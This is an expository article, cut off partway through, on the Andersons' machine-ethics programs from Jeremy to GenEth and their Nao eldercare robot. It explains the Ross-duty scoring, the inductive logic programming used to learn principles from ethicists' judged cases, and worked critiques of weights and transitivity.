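# The Andersons' Ethical Eldercare Robot and the Case-Supported Principle-Based Behavior Paradigm

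## Prima facie duties and the Andersons' first ethics programs, 2004 to 2008

The Andersons' eldercare robot is a small humanoid Nao robot that uses an ethical principle to choose each action. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built it with the roboticist Vincent Berenz. A learning program extracted the principle from cases that ethicists had already judged. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) call this method case-supported principle-based behavior, or CPB. It rests on their belief that people agree more readily about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat one another.

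The robot followed about fifteen years of work. Between 2004 and 2008 the Andersons, at first with the computer scientist Chris Armen, wrote four much smaller programs: Jeremy, W.D., MedEthEx and EthEl. Jeremy applied one ethical rule to everything. By the time they wrote EthEl, the Andersons had a list of duties, a number for each duty, and a learned rule for cases in which duties conflict. The later robot still uses all three.

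### Machine ethics and explicit ethical agents

The Andersons use the term "machine ethics" for the attempt to give machines ethical principles, or a procedure for resolving ethical dilemmas, so that the machines' own decisions are acceptable. Their 2011 collection, *Machine Ethics*, distinguishes this from ethics for the people who use machines, which makes the user responsible for good conduct.

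The philosopher James Moor supplied the terms for describing such a machine. An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably because its designer constrained it, as with a pill dispenser that cannot release a double dose. An explicit ethical agent contains a representation of ethical principles and calculates from them what to do. A full ethical agent also has the qualities people usually look for before holding someone responsible, such as consciousness and free will. *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interview with the Andersons, makes plain that they aim only at explicit agents. Susan Anderson adds that nobody has to worry about respecting machines' autonomy until machines show the qualities of full agents.

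In *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson (2010) argue for giving robots explicit principles, rather than relying on careful design alone, because programmers cannot foresee every decision a robot will face, and because a robot with a principle can cite it when someone asks for a justification.

### Ross's duties

The principles have to come from some ethical theory, and the Andersons chose that of the British philosopher W. D. Ross. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) identifies the prima facie duty as the most innovative element of his theory. A prima facie duty binds unless a stronger duty overrides it in a particular case. For example, people should keep their promises, but someone who can prevent serious harm by breaking a trivial promise should break it, even though the duty to keep it is real.

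Ross listed seven such duties and allowed that the list might change:

- fidelity (keeping promises and agreements)
- reparation (making amends for wrongs one has done)
- gratitude (returning favors)
- justice (treating people as they deserve)
- beneficence (doing good)
- nonmaleficence (not doing harm)
- self-improvement

No prima facie duty is absolute. Susan Anderson rejects Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics partly because they rank duties in a fixed order, so the top duty always overrides the others.

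Ross did not say how to decide when duties conflict, beyond consulting one's intuition. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, object that this lets people rationalize whatever they feel like doing, because they can always declare the convenient duty the weightiest. They think Ross's theory needs a decision procedure, and they look for one modeled on John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which one goes back and forth between particular judgments and general principles, using each to correct the other.

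Medical ethics posed the same problem with fewer duties. *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, uses four: beneficence, nonmaleficence, justice and respect for autonomy. A patient's decision counts as fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation well enough and is sufficiently free of both outside pressure and inner obstacles such as pain or irrational fear. Four duties are easier to handle than seven, and bioethicists agree on more cases than ethicists in other branches of applied ethics do. That agreement matters because a program that learns from ethicists' verdicts can't learn from cases on which they disagree.

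### Jeremy and W.D.

The Andersons began with a theory that needs no balancing of duties at all. Jeremy, named after Jeremy Bentham, implements hedonistic act utilitarianism, on which the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone equally. For each action and each person affected, the user enters how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be (from 2 for very pleasurable to −2 for very displeasurable) and how likely it is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program then computes

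net pleasure of an action = sum over all persons of (pleasure × likelihood)

and recommends the action with the highest total, or several actions if they tie.

Suppose two residents share a room and one asks for the radio. If the aide switches it on, the resident who asked will very likely enjoy it a great deal (2 × 0.8 = 1.6) and the roommate may be somewhat annoyed (−1 × 0.5 = −0.5), for a total of 1.1. If the aide brings headphones, the resident who asked will very likely be somewhat pleased (1 × 0.8 = 0.8) and the roommate will notice nothing, for a total of 0.8. Jeremy recommends switching on the radio because that action has the higher total.

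Anderson and colleagues thought a machine might follow Bentham's theory better than people do, because it calculates strictly and can be impartial, but they objected to the theory itself. In the standard case of killing one person to save five, if each death scores −2 and is very likely, the killing scores −1.6 and letting the five die scores −8, so Jeremy recommends the killing. Most ethicists think that is wrong. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, add that a theory concerned only with future consequences can't account for what people deserve because of their past behavior. The later programs kept one feature of Jeremy, which was to combine the intensity and duration of an effect, and the number of people affected, into a single score, now calculated for each duty.

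W.D., which bears Ross's initials, was the first attempt to implement the richer theory. The Andersons and Armen presented it in their early papers of 2004 and 2005. The program takes as input an estimate of how far each action satisfies or violates each of Ross's duties. It multiplies each estimate by a weight for that duty, adds up the products and prefers the action with the highest sum. The weights are adjustable, and the result depends on them. Suppose that breaking a promise scores −1 on fidelity and +2 on nonmaleficence, and that keeping it scores +1 and −2. With equal weights, breaking the promise wins by 1 to −1. With a weight of 3 on fidelity, keeping it wins by the same margin. Ross gave no weights, so W.D. still lacks the decision procedure that was missing from his theory. The Andersons also came to believe that no set of weights would be adequate, and the next program provides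 material for testing that belief.

### MedEthEx

MedEthEx is an advisor for one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health care worker recommended. The worker must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal as final. Three of Beauchamp and Childress's duties are relevant to the choice: nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy.

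Each action gets an integer value for each duty, from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (greatest satisfaction). For autonomy, trying again always scores −1, while accepting the refusal scores +1 if the worker believes it is less than fully autonomous and +2 if the worker believes it is fully autonomous. With two kinds of refusal, three levels of harm at stake (nil, moderate or severe) and three levels of lost benefit (nil, moderate or large), there are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 possible combinations.

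To find the rule, Anderson and colleagues used inductive logic programming (ILP), a form of machine learning that finds logical rules covering all positive examples and no negative ones. Each example was a pair of actions, and it was positive if the first action was ethically preferable to the second. Swapping the actions in a positive example made it negative. The researchers chose ILP because nobody knew the structure of the relation among duties in advance, and because people can read the rules it produces.

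Four cases served for training. The verdicts came from the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist.

1. A patient refuses, on long-standing religious grounds, an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. The worker should accept.
2. A patient refuses a drug that would only ease some symptoms of a passing virus, because he has heard false rumors about its safety. The worker should accept, since so little is at stake.
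3. A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, having convinced himself that he has no cancer. The worker should try again.
4. A patient with a disfiguring but harmless facial growth refuses simple surgery, apparently out of depression. The worker should try again.

The differential for a duty, written Δ, is one action's value for that duty minus the other action's value. The table lists values in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy, and its differentials are the better action's values minus the worse action's.

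| Case | Try again | Accept | Better action | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2, −1) | (−2, −2, 2) | Accept | (−4, −4, 3) |
| 2 | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | Accept | (0, −2, 2) |
| 3 | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | Try again | (2, 2, −2) |
| 4 | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | Try again | (0, 4, −2) |

The program used these four cases and their reversals to learn a principle with four clauses. Each clause sets a lower bound for each differential, and the first action is preferable to the second if their differentials meet every bound in at least one clause. A bound of −4 excludes nothing, because no differential can be lower.

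| Clause | Δ nonmaleficence | Δ beneficence | Δ autonomy | Combinations it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least −4 | at least −4 | at least 3 | 9 |
| 2 | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 | 2 |
| 3 | at least 1 | at least −4 | at least −2 | 6 |
| 4 | at least −4 | at least 3 | at least −2 | 1 |

Under this rule, the worker should try again only if the refusal is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate nonmaleficence to any degree or seriously violate beneficence. The worker should therefore accept every fully autonomous refusal, including one that will lead to death. When a decision is not fully autonomous, any preventable harm is enough reason to try again, but a lost benefit has to be large.

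The program asks a health care worker questions about the patient, turns the answers into duty values and computes the differentials. It then reports which action is preferable under the principle, without showing the worker the numbers. The worker is free to ignore the advice, which is one reason the Andersons began with an advisor.

Anderson and colleagues emphasize that four cases sufficed for all eighteen, and that the principle supports Ross's view that harming is worse than failing to help. Some of this is less impressive than it sounds, because the space of cases is tiny and a single rule about full autonomy covers half of it. The principle also goes beyond its evidence in one place, since no training case combines moderate harm with no lost benefit. Case 3 has both moderate harm and a moderate loss of benefit, and a clause requiring both would have fitted the four cases just as well.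 The learning program was biased toward clauses with fewer restrictions, which partly explains why the principle covers "any violation of nonmaleficence". The researchers acknowledge that the learned region is partly speculative, and that a contrary case would make the program revise it.

### Could weights have done the job?

Anderson and colleagues assert, without proving it in that paper, that linear weights cannot capture how the duties relate. The four training cases are enough to check this claim. Let the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy be n, b and a. A weighted sum gets a case right if the weighted differentials add up to more than zero.

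Case 2 requires a > b, and case 4 requires 2b > a, so a and b must both be positive. Case 3 requires n + b > a, and case 1 requires 3a > 4(n + b). Together, cases 1 and 3 require 3a > 4a, which is impossible when a is positive. The claim that no weights reproduce the four verdicts is therefore correct.

Six years later, two researchers in Amsterdam built a weighted system anyway. In *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do* (2012), Pontier and Hoorn gave autonomy a weight of 1, nonmaleficence 0.74 and beneficence 0.52, and tested the system on six cases from Buchanan and Brock, including the Andersons' four. They halved the Andersons' duty values. The weights alone gave the right answer in every case except the one in which a patient refused an antibiotic on religious grounds. Trying again to persuade the patient scored −0.5 + 0.74 + 0.52 = 0.76, and accepting the refusal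 scored 1 − 0.74 − 0.52 = −0.26, so the system would have tried again when the ethicists wanted the refusal accepted. Pontier and Hoorn granted that the Andersons had a point and added a rule that gives 2 extra points to any action that fully satisfies autonomy.

They may have granted too much, because the extra 2 points do not need a separate rule. Autonomy has a weight of 1, so adding 2 points to an action that scores 1 on autonomy is the same as scoring full autonomy as 3. With that score, the weighted sums agree with the MedEthEx principle on 17 of the 18 combinations. The exception is a refusal that is not fully autonomous, with moderate harm and no lost benefit. This is the combination missing from the Andersons' training cases, and it is not among the six test cases either. Raising the weight on nonmaleficence from 0.74 to 1.1 removes this last disagreement.

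So the Andersons' claim holds for the numbers they chose, but we can learn little from it about medical judgment itself. Someone who scores a fully autonomous refusal far above a doubtful one can use weights alone. The better argument for ILP is practical. The Andersons' program found its thresholds from the cases and printed them in a form an ethicist can dispute, whereas Pontier and Hoorn needed their extra rule to satisfy the experts on the religious refusal.

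### EthEl

*ETHEL* (Anderson and Anderson, 2008), presented at a symposium on AI in eldercare, describes EthEl, which acts on its own conclusions, whereas MedEthEx left the decision to a human being. EthEl reminds a patient to take medication and, if the patient does not comply, decides whether to notify an overseer, usually a physician. It uses the same three duties as MedEthEx, but notifying the overseer replaces the option of trying again.

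The overseer enters the time the dose is due, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, the hours until that harm would occur, the greatest good the drug could do, and the hours until that good would be lost. The program uses these figures to adjust the duty values as time passes. It reminds the patient once reminding is preferable to not reminding under the principle, and it notifies the overseer of a refusal only when the patient could be harmed or lose considerable benefit.

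In a made-up example, the values start at zero and change at a steady rate, and notifying scores 2 lower than not notifying on autonomy, the largest gap that MedEthEx's third and fourth clauses allow. If missing the dose leads to severe harm in four hours, the nonmaleficence value of notifying rises from 0 to 2 while that of not notifying falls from 0 to −2. The differential grows by one point an hour, and the program sends its message after the first hour. If only a large benefit is at stake over the same four hours, the program sends its message after three hours, when the differential reaches the required 3. With a small benefit, the differential stops at 2, so the program sends no message.

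Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, take up a case of this last sort from the Andersons' work. A patient refuses a drug that would make her a little more comfortable. In the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy, the actions score:

- Notify: (0, 1, −2)
- Don't notify: (0, −1, 2)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives (0, −2, 4). The autonomy differential of 4 exceeds the 3 that MedEthEx's first clause requires, so under the principle, not notifying is preferable. The ethicists gave the same answer. The reverse subtraction, (0, 2, −4), satisfies none of the four clauses.

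With autonomy scored at 2 against −2, the first clause holds however grave the harm becomes, so a program that used these scores throughout would never call the doctor. Either the autonomy scores must be closer together or the principle must change. The principle had changed by 2010, when Anderson and Anderson wrote that the robot should challenge the patient whenever doing otherwise would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. This version drops the condition that the refusal be less than fully autonomous, although it still assumes that the patient is a competent adult. It therefore departs from MedEthEx, which lets such a patient refuse a life-saving antibiotic. The change is probably defensible, since a physician who is notified can still decide to respect the refusal.

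The reminder case may not need Ross's theory at all. Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, argue that a utilitarian rule reaches the same verdict in the Andersons' eldercare example. If they are right, EthEl's good behavior in that example is not evidence for a theory with several duties over a theory with one. The case for Ross has to come from dilemmas where the two theories give different verdicts, such as whether to kill one person to save five, and a robot that gives medication reminders faces few of those.

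EthEl also had few options, since it decided only whether to give a reminder and whether to send a notification. Anderson and Anderson put the same kind of program into a Nao robot that could walk to the patient and bring the medicine, and they acknowledged that a robot with a full day's work would need a more complicated principle. Such a robot has to weigh charging its battery against a resident's request for a drink, and neither Ross nor Beauchamp and Childress listed a duty for that.

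## How GenEth learns an ethical principle from judged cases

For MedEthEx and EthEl, the Andersons fixed the duties and the range of scores before entering any cases. That was reasonable in medicine, where Beauchamp and Childress had already supplied a list of duties. No such list exists for a robot with a low battery or a car with a careless driver, so GenEth, the Andersons' general ethical dilemma analyzer, starts with no duties. An ethicist describes a dilemma, enters cases one at a time and marks the better action in each. The program builds up the duties, their ranges and the principle as the ethicist adds cases.

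In *GenEth* (2014), Anderson and Anderson report using the program on four kinds of dilemma: medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They published a longer journal article with the same name in 2018.

### The representation

GenEth represents everything in whole numbers.

- A feature is something about an action that counts for or against it, such as harm. Its number gives the degree to which the feature is present (positive) or absent (negative).
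- A duty is an obligation to maximize or minimize one feature. Its value is the feature's own number for a duty to maximize, and that number with the sign reversed for a duty to minimize.
- An action is a list of duty values, one for each duty.
- A case is the list of differentials between two actions. It is positive if they are the better action's values minus the worse action's, and negative the other way round.
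- A principle is a rule p(x, y) that is true if action x is ethically preferable to action y.

With n duties and m clauses, a principle has the form

p(x, y) = (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,₁) or … or (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,ₘ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,ₘ)

where each Δd is x's value for a duty minus y's, and each v is a lower bound. Each pair of brackets encloses one clause.

A principle is complete if it covers every positive case and consistent if it covers no negative case. GenEth searches for the most general principle that is both, so that the principle also applies to cases nobody has entered.

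GenEth considers only the values of an action's ethical features. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that time and probability matter in ethics, but they classify them as "meta-features", which affect the value of a feature without being features themselves. A system must work out the feature values before it can apply the principle.

### What happens when two cases conflict

GenEth gains duties and wider ranges mainly when the verdicts on two cases contradict each other. If two cases have the same features to the same degrees, the same action can't be right in one and wrong in the other. If the ethicist stands by both verdicts, the cases must differ in a way the numbers don't yet reflect. Either one case has a feature the other lacks, or one has more of a feature they share.

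Suppose an ethicist is judging speeding drivers and has entered only two features, respect for the driver's autonomy and keeping within the speed limit, each on a scale from −1 to 1. One driver is rushing a passenger to a hospital, and the car should leave him in control. Another is driving far too fast for no reason, and the car should take over. In both cases, taking control scores (−1, 1) and leaving the driver in control scores (1, −1). The ethicist can separate the cases by adding a feature for preventing harm, which is at stake only on the way to the hospital, or by widening the speed scale to run from −2 to 2, so that driving far too fast scores worse than ordinary speeding.

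This is a sensible way to make an ethicist say what matters, but it depends on the verdicts being right. An ethicist who has made a mistake can also remove the contradiction by inventing a feature, and GenEth cannot detect the mistake.

A positive and a negative case can conflict without being identical. Clauses contain only lower bounds, so if a positive case satisfies a clause, any case whose differentials are at least as high on every duty satisfies it too. No principle of this form can therefore fit the cases if a negative case is at least as high as a positive case on every duty. If there is no such pair, a principle always exists, since each positive case can have its own clause with its own differentials as the bounds. GenEth searches for a shorter and more general principle than that.

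### Learning from the driving cases

Anderson and Anderson illustrate the method by asking whether a car should take control from a driver who is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something. Five duties are relevant, all to be maximized: preventing collisions, staying in the lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping within the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. The table shows the positive version of each case.

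| Case | Situation | Better action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | The driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | The driver is speeding to get a passenger to a hospital | Leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
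| 4 | The driver, alone, brakes for a hay bale with another vehicle close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | The driver is greatly exceeding the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | The driver is about to hit a person and has not braked | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The scores are rough. The harm differential is 4 for the hay bale and only 2 for the person in the road.

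Case 1 involves only collision, lane and autonomy. In that order, taking control scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver in control scores (1, −1, 1), so the positive case is (0, 0, 2) and the negative case is (0, 0, −2). Duty values run from −1 to 1, and differentials therefore run from −2 to 2. GenEth begins with the clause (−2, −2, −2), which every possible case satisfies, and raises the bounds until the negative case no longer does. Raising the autonomy bound by one point is enough:

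(−2, −2, −1)

At this stage the principle is only about autonomy, and it gets case 2 backwards. The positive case, (0, 2, −2), falls below the autonomy bound, while the negative case, (0, −2, 2), satisfies it. GenEth starts again from (−2, −2, −2). Excluding both negative cases takes a bound of −1 on lane as well as on autonomy, but the resulting clause leaves out the positive case 2. GenEth then adds another clause and raises its lane bound to 1. The principle is now

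(−2, −1, −1) or (−2, 1, −2)

| Differentials | Satisfies (−2, −1, −1)? | Satisfies (−2, 1, −2)? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, positive: (0, 0, 2) | Yes | No, lane is 0 | Yes |
| Case 1, negative: (0, 0, −2) | No, autonomy is −2 | No, lane is 0 | No |
| Case 2, positive: (0, 2, −2) | No, autonomy is −2 | Yes | Yes |
| Case 2, negative: (0, −2, 2) | No, lane is −2 | No, lane is −2 | No |

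Case 2 also shows how much GenEth relies on the ethicist. According to Anderson and Anderson, the program infers a duty to minimize a feature if the feature is absent from the better action or present in the worse one. In case 2 the better action overrides the driver, so the rule, taken literally, would produce a duty to minimize respect for autonomy if case 2 came first. The program displays the features and duties of each case for the ethicist to confirm, and the ethicist would presumably catch the error then.

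Case 3 adds the duties about speed and harm. The two existing clauses already handle it, so the principle stays the same. Case 4 needs wider ranges for collision and harm, with duty values from −2 to 2 and differentials from −4 to 4. Its negative version, (−1, 0, 2, 0, −4), satisfies the clause that protects autonomy, so GenEth adds a lower bound of −3 on the harm differential to that clause. GenEth also adds a clause requiring a collision differential of at least 1 to cover the positive version.

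### The principle from all six cases

After all six cases, the principle has five clauses. The names are only for convenience.

| Clause | Condition | Positive cases covered |
|---|---|---|
| Lane | Δlane ≥ 1 | 2 |
| Collision | Δcollision ≥ 1 | 4 |
| Harm | Δharm ≥ 1 | 3, 4, 6 |
| Speed | Δspeed ≥ 1 and Δharm ≥ −1 | 5 |
| Autonomy | Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1 and Δspeed ≥ −1 and Δharm ≥ −1 | 1 |

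Under this principle, one action is preferable to another if it does better at staying in the lane, avoiding a collision or preventing harm. It is also preferable if it does better on speed and is no more than one point worse on harm, or if it is no more than one point worse on each of lane, autonomy, speed and harm. In Anderson and Anderson's looser summary, staying in the lane is important, the car should avoid collisions and harm to people, and it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life.

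The six cases do not fully determine the principle. It would still fit them without the collision clause, because case 4 also satisfies the harm clause. It would also fit them if the speed bound in the autonomy clause were −3 instead of −1, which is odd because GenEth is meant to find the most general principle.

That bound can change what the car should do. If the speeding driver in case 3 had no passenger who needed a hospital, but the speed and autonomy scores stayed the same, the differentials in favor of taking control would be −2 for autonomy and 2 for speed, which satisfy the speed clause. The differentials for leaving the driver in control would be 2 for autonomy and −2 for speed, which satisfy no clause, so the car should take over. With a bound of −3, leaving the driver in control would satisfy the autonomy clause and the two actions would tie. The only training case about speeding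 without an excuse has a driver who is "greatly exceeding" the limit, so the principle's verdict on a driver who speeds less goes beyond its training. When Anderson and Anderson later tested the principle, they asked ethicists about a driver "mildly exceeding" the limit, and the project's own ethicist agreed with the program's answer.

### Does the principle put actions in order?

Anderson and Anderson write that a principle can define a transitive relation that sorts any set of actions, not just a pair, into ranked groups of equally good actions. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) repeats this claim and makes it the basis of CPB, because a robot is supposed to rank its possible actions and perform the best one.

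The driving principle fails this requirement. The calculation that follows is not the Andersons' own, but it needs only three actions, scored on lane, speed and harm in that order, with zeros for collision and autonomy:

- a = (1, −1, −1)
- b = (−1, 1, 1)
- c = (1, −1, 1)

| Comparison | Differentials | Clause satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | (2, −2, −2) | Lane |
| b over a | (−2, 2, 2) | Harm, speed |
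| b over c | (−2, 2, 0) | Speed |
| c over b | (2, −2, 0) | Lane |
| c over a | (0, 0, 2) | Harm, autonomy |
| a over c | (0, 0, −2) | None |

The principle ranks a over b and also b over a. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018) explain in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* that satisfying a clause means "ethically preferable (or equal)", and that if the comparison succeeds both ways, neither action is better. So a and b are equal, and so are b and c. If the relation were transitive, a and c would be equal too, but the principle ranks c strictly above a, as it clearly should, since the two actions differ only in that c prevents harm.

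The mistake is treating a and b as equal. Action a stays in the lane and lets someone come to harm, while b leaves the lane and prevents the harm. The lane clause sets no limit on harm, so even a small gain in lane-keeping satisfies it, no matter how much harm results.

This could affect what a machine does. If a program sorts the list a, b, c by comparing neighbors, it will find that a is at least as good as b and that b is at least as good as c, and leave a at the top. Liao and colleagues define a solution as any action that comes first in some ordering. In their proofs, they assume that the first action is at least as good as every other action in the list, which is false here because a is not at least as good as c.

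The failure is less serious than it might have been, because strict preferences under this principle cannot form a cycle. If x is strictly better than y, then y satisfies no clause against x, so x must be at least as good on lane, collision and harm. All the actions in a cycle would therefore be equal on those three duties. With harm equal, the speed clause forces them to be equal on speed as well. Only autonomy could then differ, and it would have to rise at every step yet return to its starting value, which is impossible. So any finite list contains at least one action that nothing else strictly beats. Instead of sorting, which is the wrong procedure for this principle, a program could safely compare every pair and discard the beaten actions. Here it would keep b and c and reject a.

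Anderson and Anderson's general reply to complaints about the driving principle is that it comes from relatively few cases, so it does not cover everything an assisted-driving system might do, and more cases would probably refine it. The principle's verdicts on untested cases are provisional. GenEth suggests what kind of case to enter next.

This answers the complaint about a and b well. If an ethicist entered that pair and judged b to be better, GenEth would have to restrict the lane clause, and the tie would disappear. The same answer is weak against the complaint about ordering. Completeness and consistency are conditions on pairs of actions, but transitivity is a condition on three at a time, and the learning procedure never checks for it. Enough cases would eventually secure transitivity if the ethicists' own verdicts were transitive. But the driving scales allow 9,112 different comparisons,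 not counting reversals, and GenEth learned from six. The Andersons turned to rules because they thought an exhaustive list of preferences would be difficult or impossible to write. A check for transitivity within GenEth would be a better remedy than thousands more cases.

### Why inductive logic programming?

Anderson and Anderson repeat two arguments for ILP from the time of MedEthEx, that no set of weights captures the relations among duties and that people can read the rules ILP produces. They add that ILP suits a field in which agreed examples are scarce. A system can also explain a decision by reporting which clause made one action preferable to another and tracing that clause to the cases it was learned from. GenEth shows the links between clauses and cases in a graph, next to an English version of each clause.

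Anderson and Anderson compare ILP with two other methods. Support vector machines, which classify examples by finding a boundary between them, can also handle nonlinear relations, but it is almost impossible to get an explanation from the resulting models. Researchers can extract rules from such a model, but the rules may overlap or leave gaps, or the extraction may use up training cases, which are scarce in ethics. Decision trees, which classify by a sequence of tests, produce readable rules. On the driving cases, though, they found that the rule from a tree covered fewer new examples than GenEth's principle and was harder to understand.

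The driving example does not support the argument against weights. If collision, autonomy and speed each have a weight of 1, and lane and harm each have a weight of 2, the weighted differentials for the six positive cases are 2, 2, 4, 7, 2 and 2. All are above zero, so these weights reproduce every verdict. They also give each action a single score (−1 for a, 1 for b and 3 for c), which guarantees a transitive ordering. Other weights would fit the six cases just as well and would rank some new actions differently, so using weights does not make up for the shortage of evidence. But for these six cases, the weighted rule is readable, simpler than the clauses, and ranks actions transitively. The case for clauses has to rest on examples like MedEthEx, where no weights can reproduce the verdicts from the Andersons' scores.

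The 2014 paper mentions neural networks only as related work, in a project by Marcello Guarini that classified cases of killing and letting die, and does not make a similar argument against them. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) does argue that standard machine learning needs a huge number of examples and hides its reasoning, whereas inductive logic programming (ILP) can generalize from a few examples and produces rules that people can inspect and correct.

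That contrast is weaker now. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) presents a neural network that turns labeled examples into a readable rule, made up of alternative conditions like the Andersons' principles, without retraining for each new subject. Researchers also combine the two methods by using ILP to explain what another system has learned. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) extract rules from agents trained by trial and error and measure how well the rules match the agents' behavior. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) similarly uses ILASP, an ILP system, to explain networks that learn preferences. In its examples, much as in GenEth's, one option ranks above another, but ILASP can leave an example uncovered in exchange for a penalty, so one mistaken verdict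 need not distort the whole rule. ILASP can also express preferences as penalties on the options themselves, which makes the ordering transitive.

Work on learning moral or legal rules continues. *XAI-LAW* (2026) applies ILP to legal decisions. In *Towards practical ethics for AI* (2026), Dyoub, Lisi and colleagues propose a logic-based framework for deriving ethical rules from experience and illustrate it with medical cases. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) addresses Ross's problem of conflicting duties without using ILP. Its agents derive obligations from rules that allow exceptions, and use priorities among the rules when they cannot meet every obligation.

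## How the eldercare robot uses a principle to choose its next action

GenEth's principles compare two actions at a time, but a robot has to pick one action from everything it could do next. Under CPB, the robot uses the principle to rank its possible actions, performs the highest-ranked one, and ranks them again whenever circumstances change. Anderson and Anderson set out CPB as a general method in 2015.

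### What CPB requires

A designer needs four things before building such a system:

- an ethical theory, for which the Andersons chose Ross's prima facie duties
- a way to represent duties, actions and cases, for which they used GenEth's whole numbers
- a list of the system's ethically significant actions
- cases whose right answer ethicists agree on

The running system must also work out the current duty values of every action on the list. It ranks only these actions. Once the robot has chosen to remind a patient, ordinary software controls its walking and speech.

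The Andersons' central claim is that the robot should use the principle to choose the best action at every moment, not only to veto bad ones. The usual contrast is with the ethical governor that Ronald Arkin's group designed for autonomous weapons. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes the governor as intercepting commands that involve lethal force and blocking any that break the rules of war. A program that only blocks commands can't send a robot to a resident in distress unless other software has proposed going.

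Anderson and Anderson add that even the choice between staying awake and going to sleep has an ethical side, because staying awake uses energy and shortens the machine's life. Michael Anderson similarly said in the Great Bend Tribune's *Will your family robot share your family's values* that a robot that wastes its battery will be less ready to help someone later. This is convincing, since a flat battery could mean a missed dose. But treating such choices as ethical makes the method demanding, because someone has to score all of them.

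The 2015 paper illustrates CPB with an imagined day in an assisted living facility. The robot leaves its charger, makes its rounds, fetches a nurse for a distressed resident and lets another resident postpone a drug that would make him more comfortable. Later, when more delay would soon leave him in pain, it reminds him again and then tells a nurse. When a resident asks for a book he can't reach, the robot assigns duty values to this new task and sorts its list of actions again. Anderson and Anderson do not explain how a robot would find the right values for a new kind of request. The robots they built had short, fixed lists of actions.

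### The 2010 robot

In 2010, Anderson and Anderson programmed a Nao robot to remind patients to take their medication. They believed it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions. It could walk to the patient with the medicine, hold a simple conversation, and email the overseer.

The overseer entered the same information as for EthEl, and the robot used it to raise or lower the duty values of its actions as time passed. If the change is steady, the rule is

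change per hour = greatest harm or good ÷ hours until it occurs or is lost

If "some" counts as 1 and "considerable" as 2, a missed dose that would cause considerable harm after eight hours changes the harm value by 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25 an hour. Missing a drug with some benefit, which the patient would lose after two hours, changes the benefit value by 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 an hour. The value for the less important drug therefore changes faster at first, but it stops at 1 after two hours, while the harm value keeps growing until it reaches 2. Like EthEl, the robot notified the overseer only over possible harm or a considerable loss of benefit, so missing the less important drug would never lead to a notification.

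The robot could also violate the patient's autonomy by reminding too often or notifying too soon. It timed these actions using the overseer's estimates and did not monitor the patient's health. If the overseer entered eight hours as the time until harm, but the harm came after four, the robot would send its email too late. In *The ethical robot* (Buckley and Eckhardt, 2010), Michael Anderson said the research was in its early stages.

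### Six actions and seven duties

By 2017 the Andersons were working with Vincent Berenz, a roboticist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and the list of duties had grown from three to seven. Dennis and Fisher describe a version that ran on a simulator for Nao robots. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) then reported both a simulated robot and a real one.

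The robot has six possible actions:

- **Charge:** charge the battery until it has enough power.
- **Remind:** tell the patient that a medication is due, and bring it.
- **Engage:** approach a patient who has not moved for some time.
- **Warn:** tell a patient who refuses medication or does not respond that the robot will notify an overseer.
- **Notify:** contact the overseer if the warning has no effect.
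- **Seek task:** return to a waiting position where people can give it work.

The seven duties are to keep commitments, stay ready for work, protect the patient from harm, do the patient good, avoid long spells without interaction, respect autonomy, and keep the patient from staying immobile for too long. Dennis and Fisher note that these duties differ in kind, since readiness mostly means battery charge and "good" is far more abstract.

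One decision takes five steps.

1. The robot collects sensor data, such as its battery level, movement in the room and the patient's spoken replies, and combines them with what the overseer has entered.
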